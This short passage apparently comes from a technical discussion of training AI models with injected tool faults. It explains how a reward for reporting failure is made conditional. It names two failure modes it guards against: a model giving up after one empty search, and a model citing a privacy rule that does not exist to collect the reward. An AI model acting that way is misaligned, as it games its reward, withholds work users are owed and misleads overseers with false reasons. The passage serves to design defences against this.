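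The reward v needs conditions, because a model that received it for every report of failure could learn to give up after one empty search. Training software that injects the faults has a record of which calls it broke and whether another route to the answer exists, so it can withhold v until the model has tried the reasonable alternatives. The software would also have to check the model's stated reason against the transcript, or the model could receive v for citing a privacy rule that doesn't exist.
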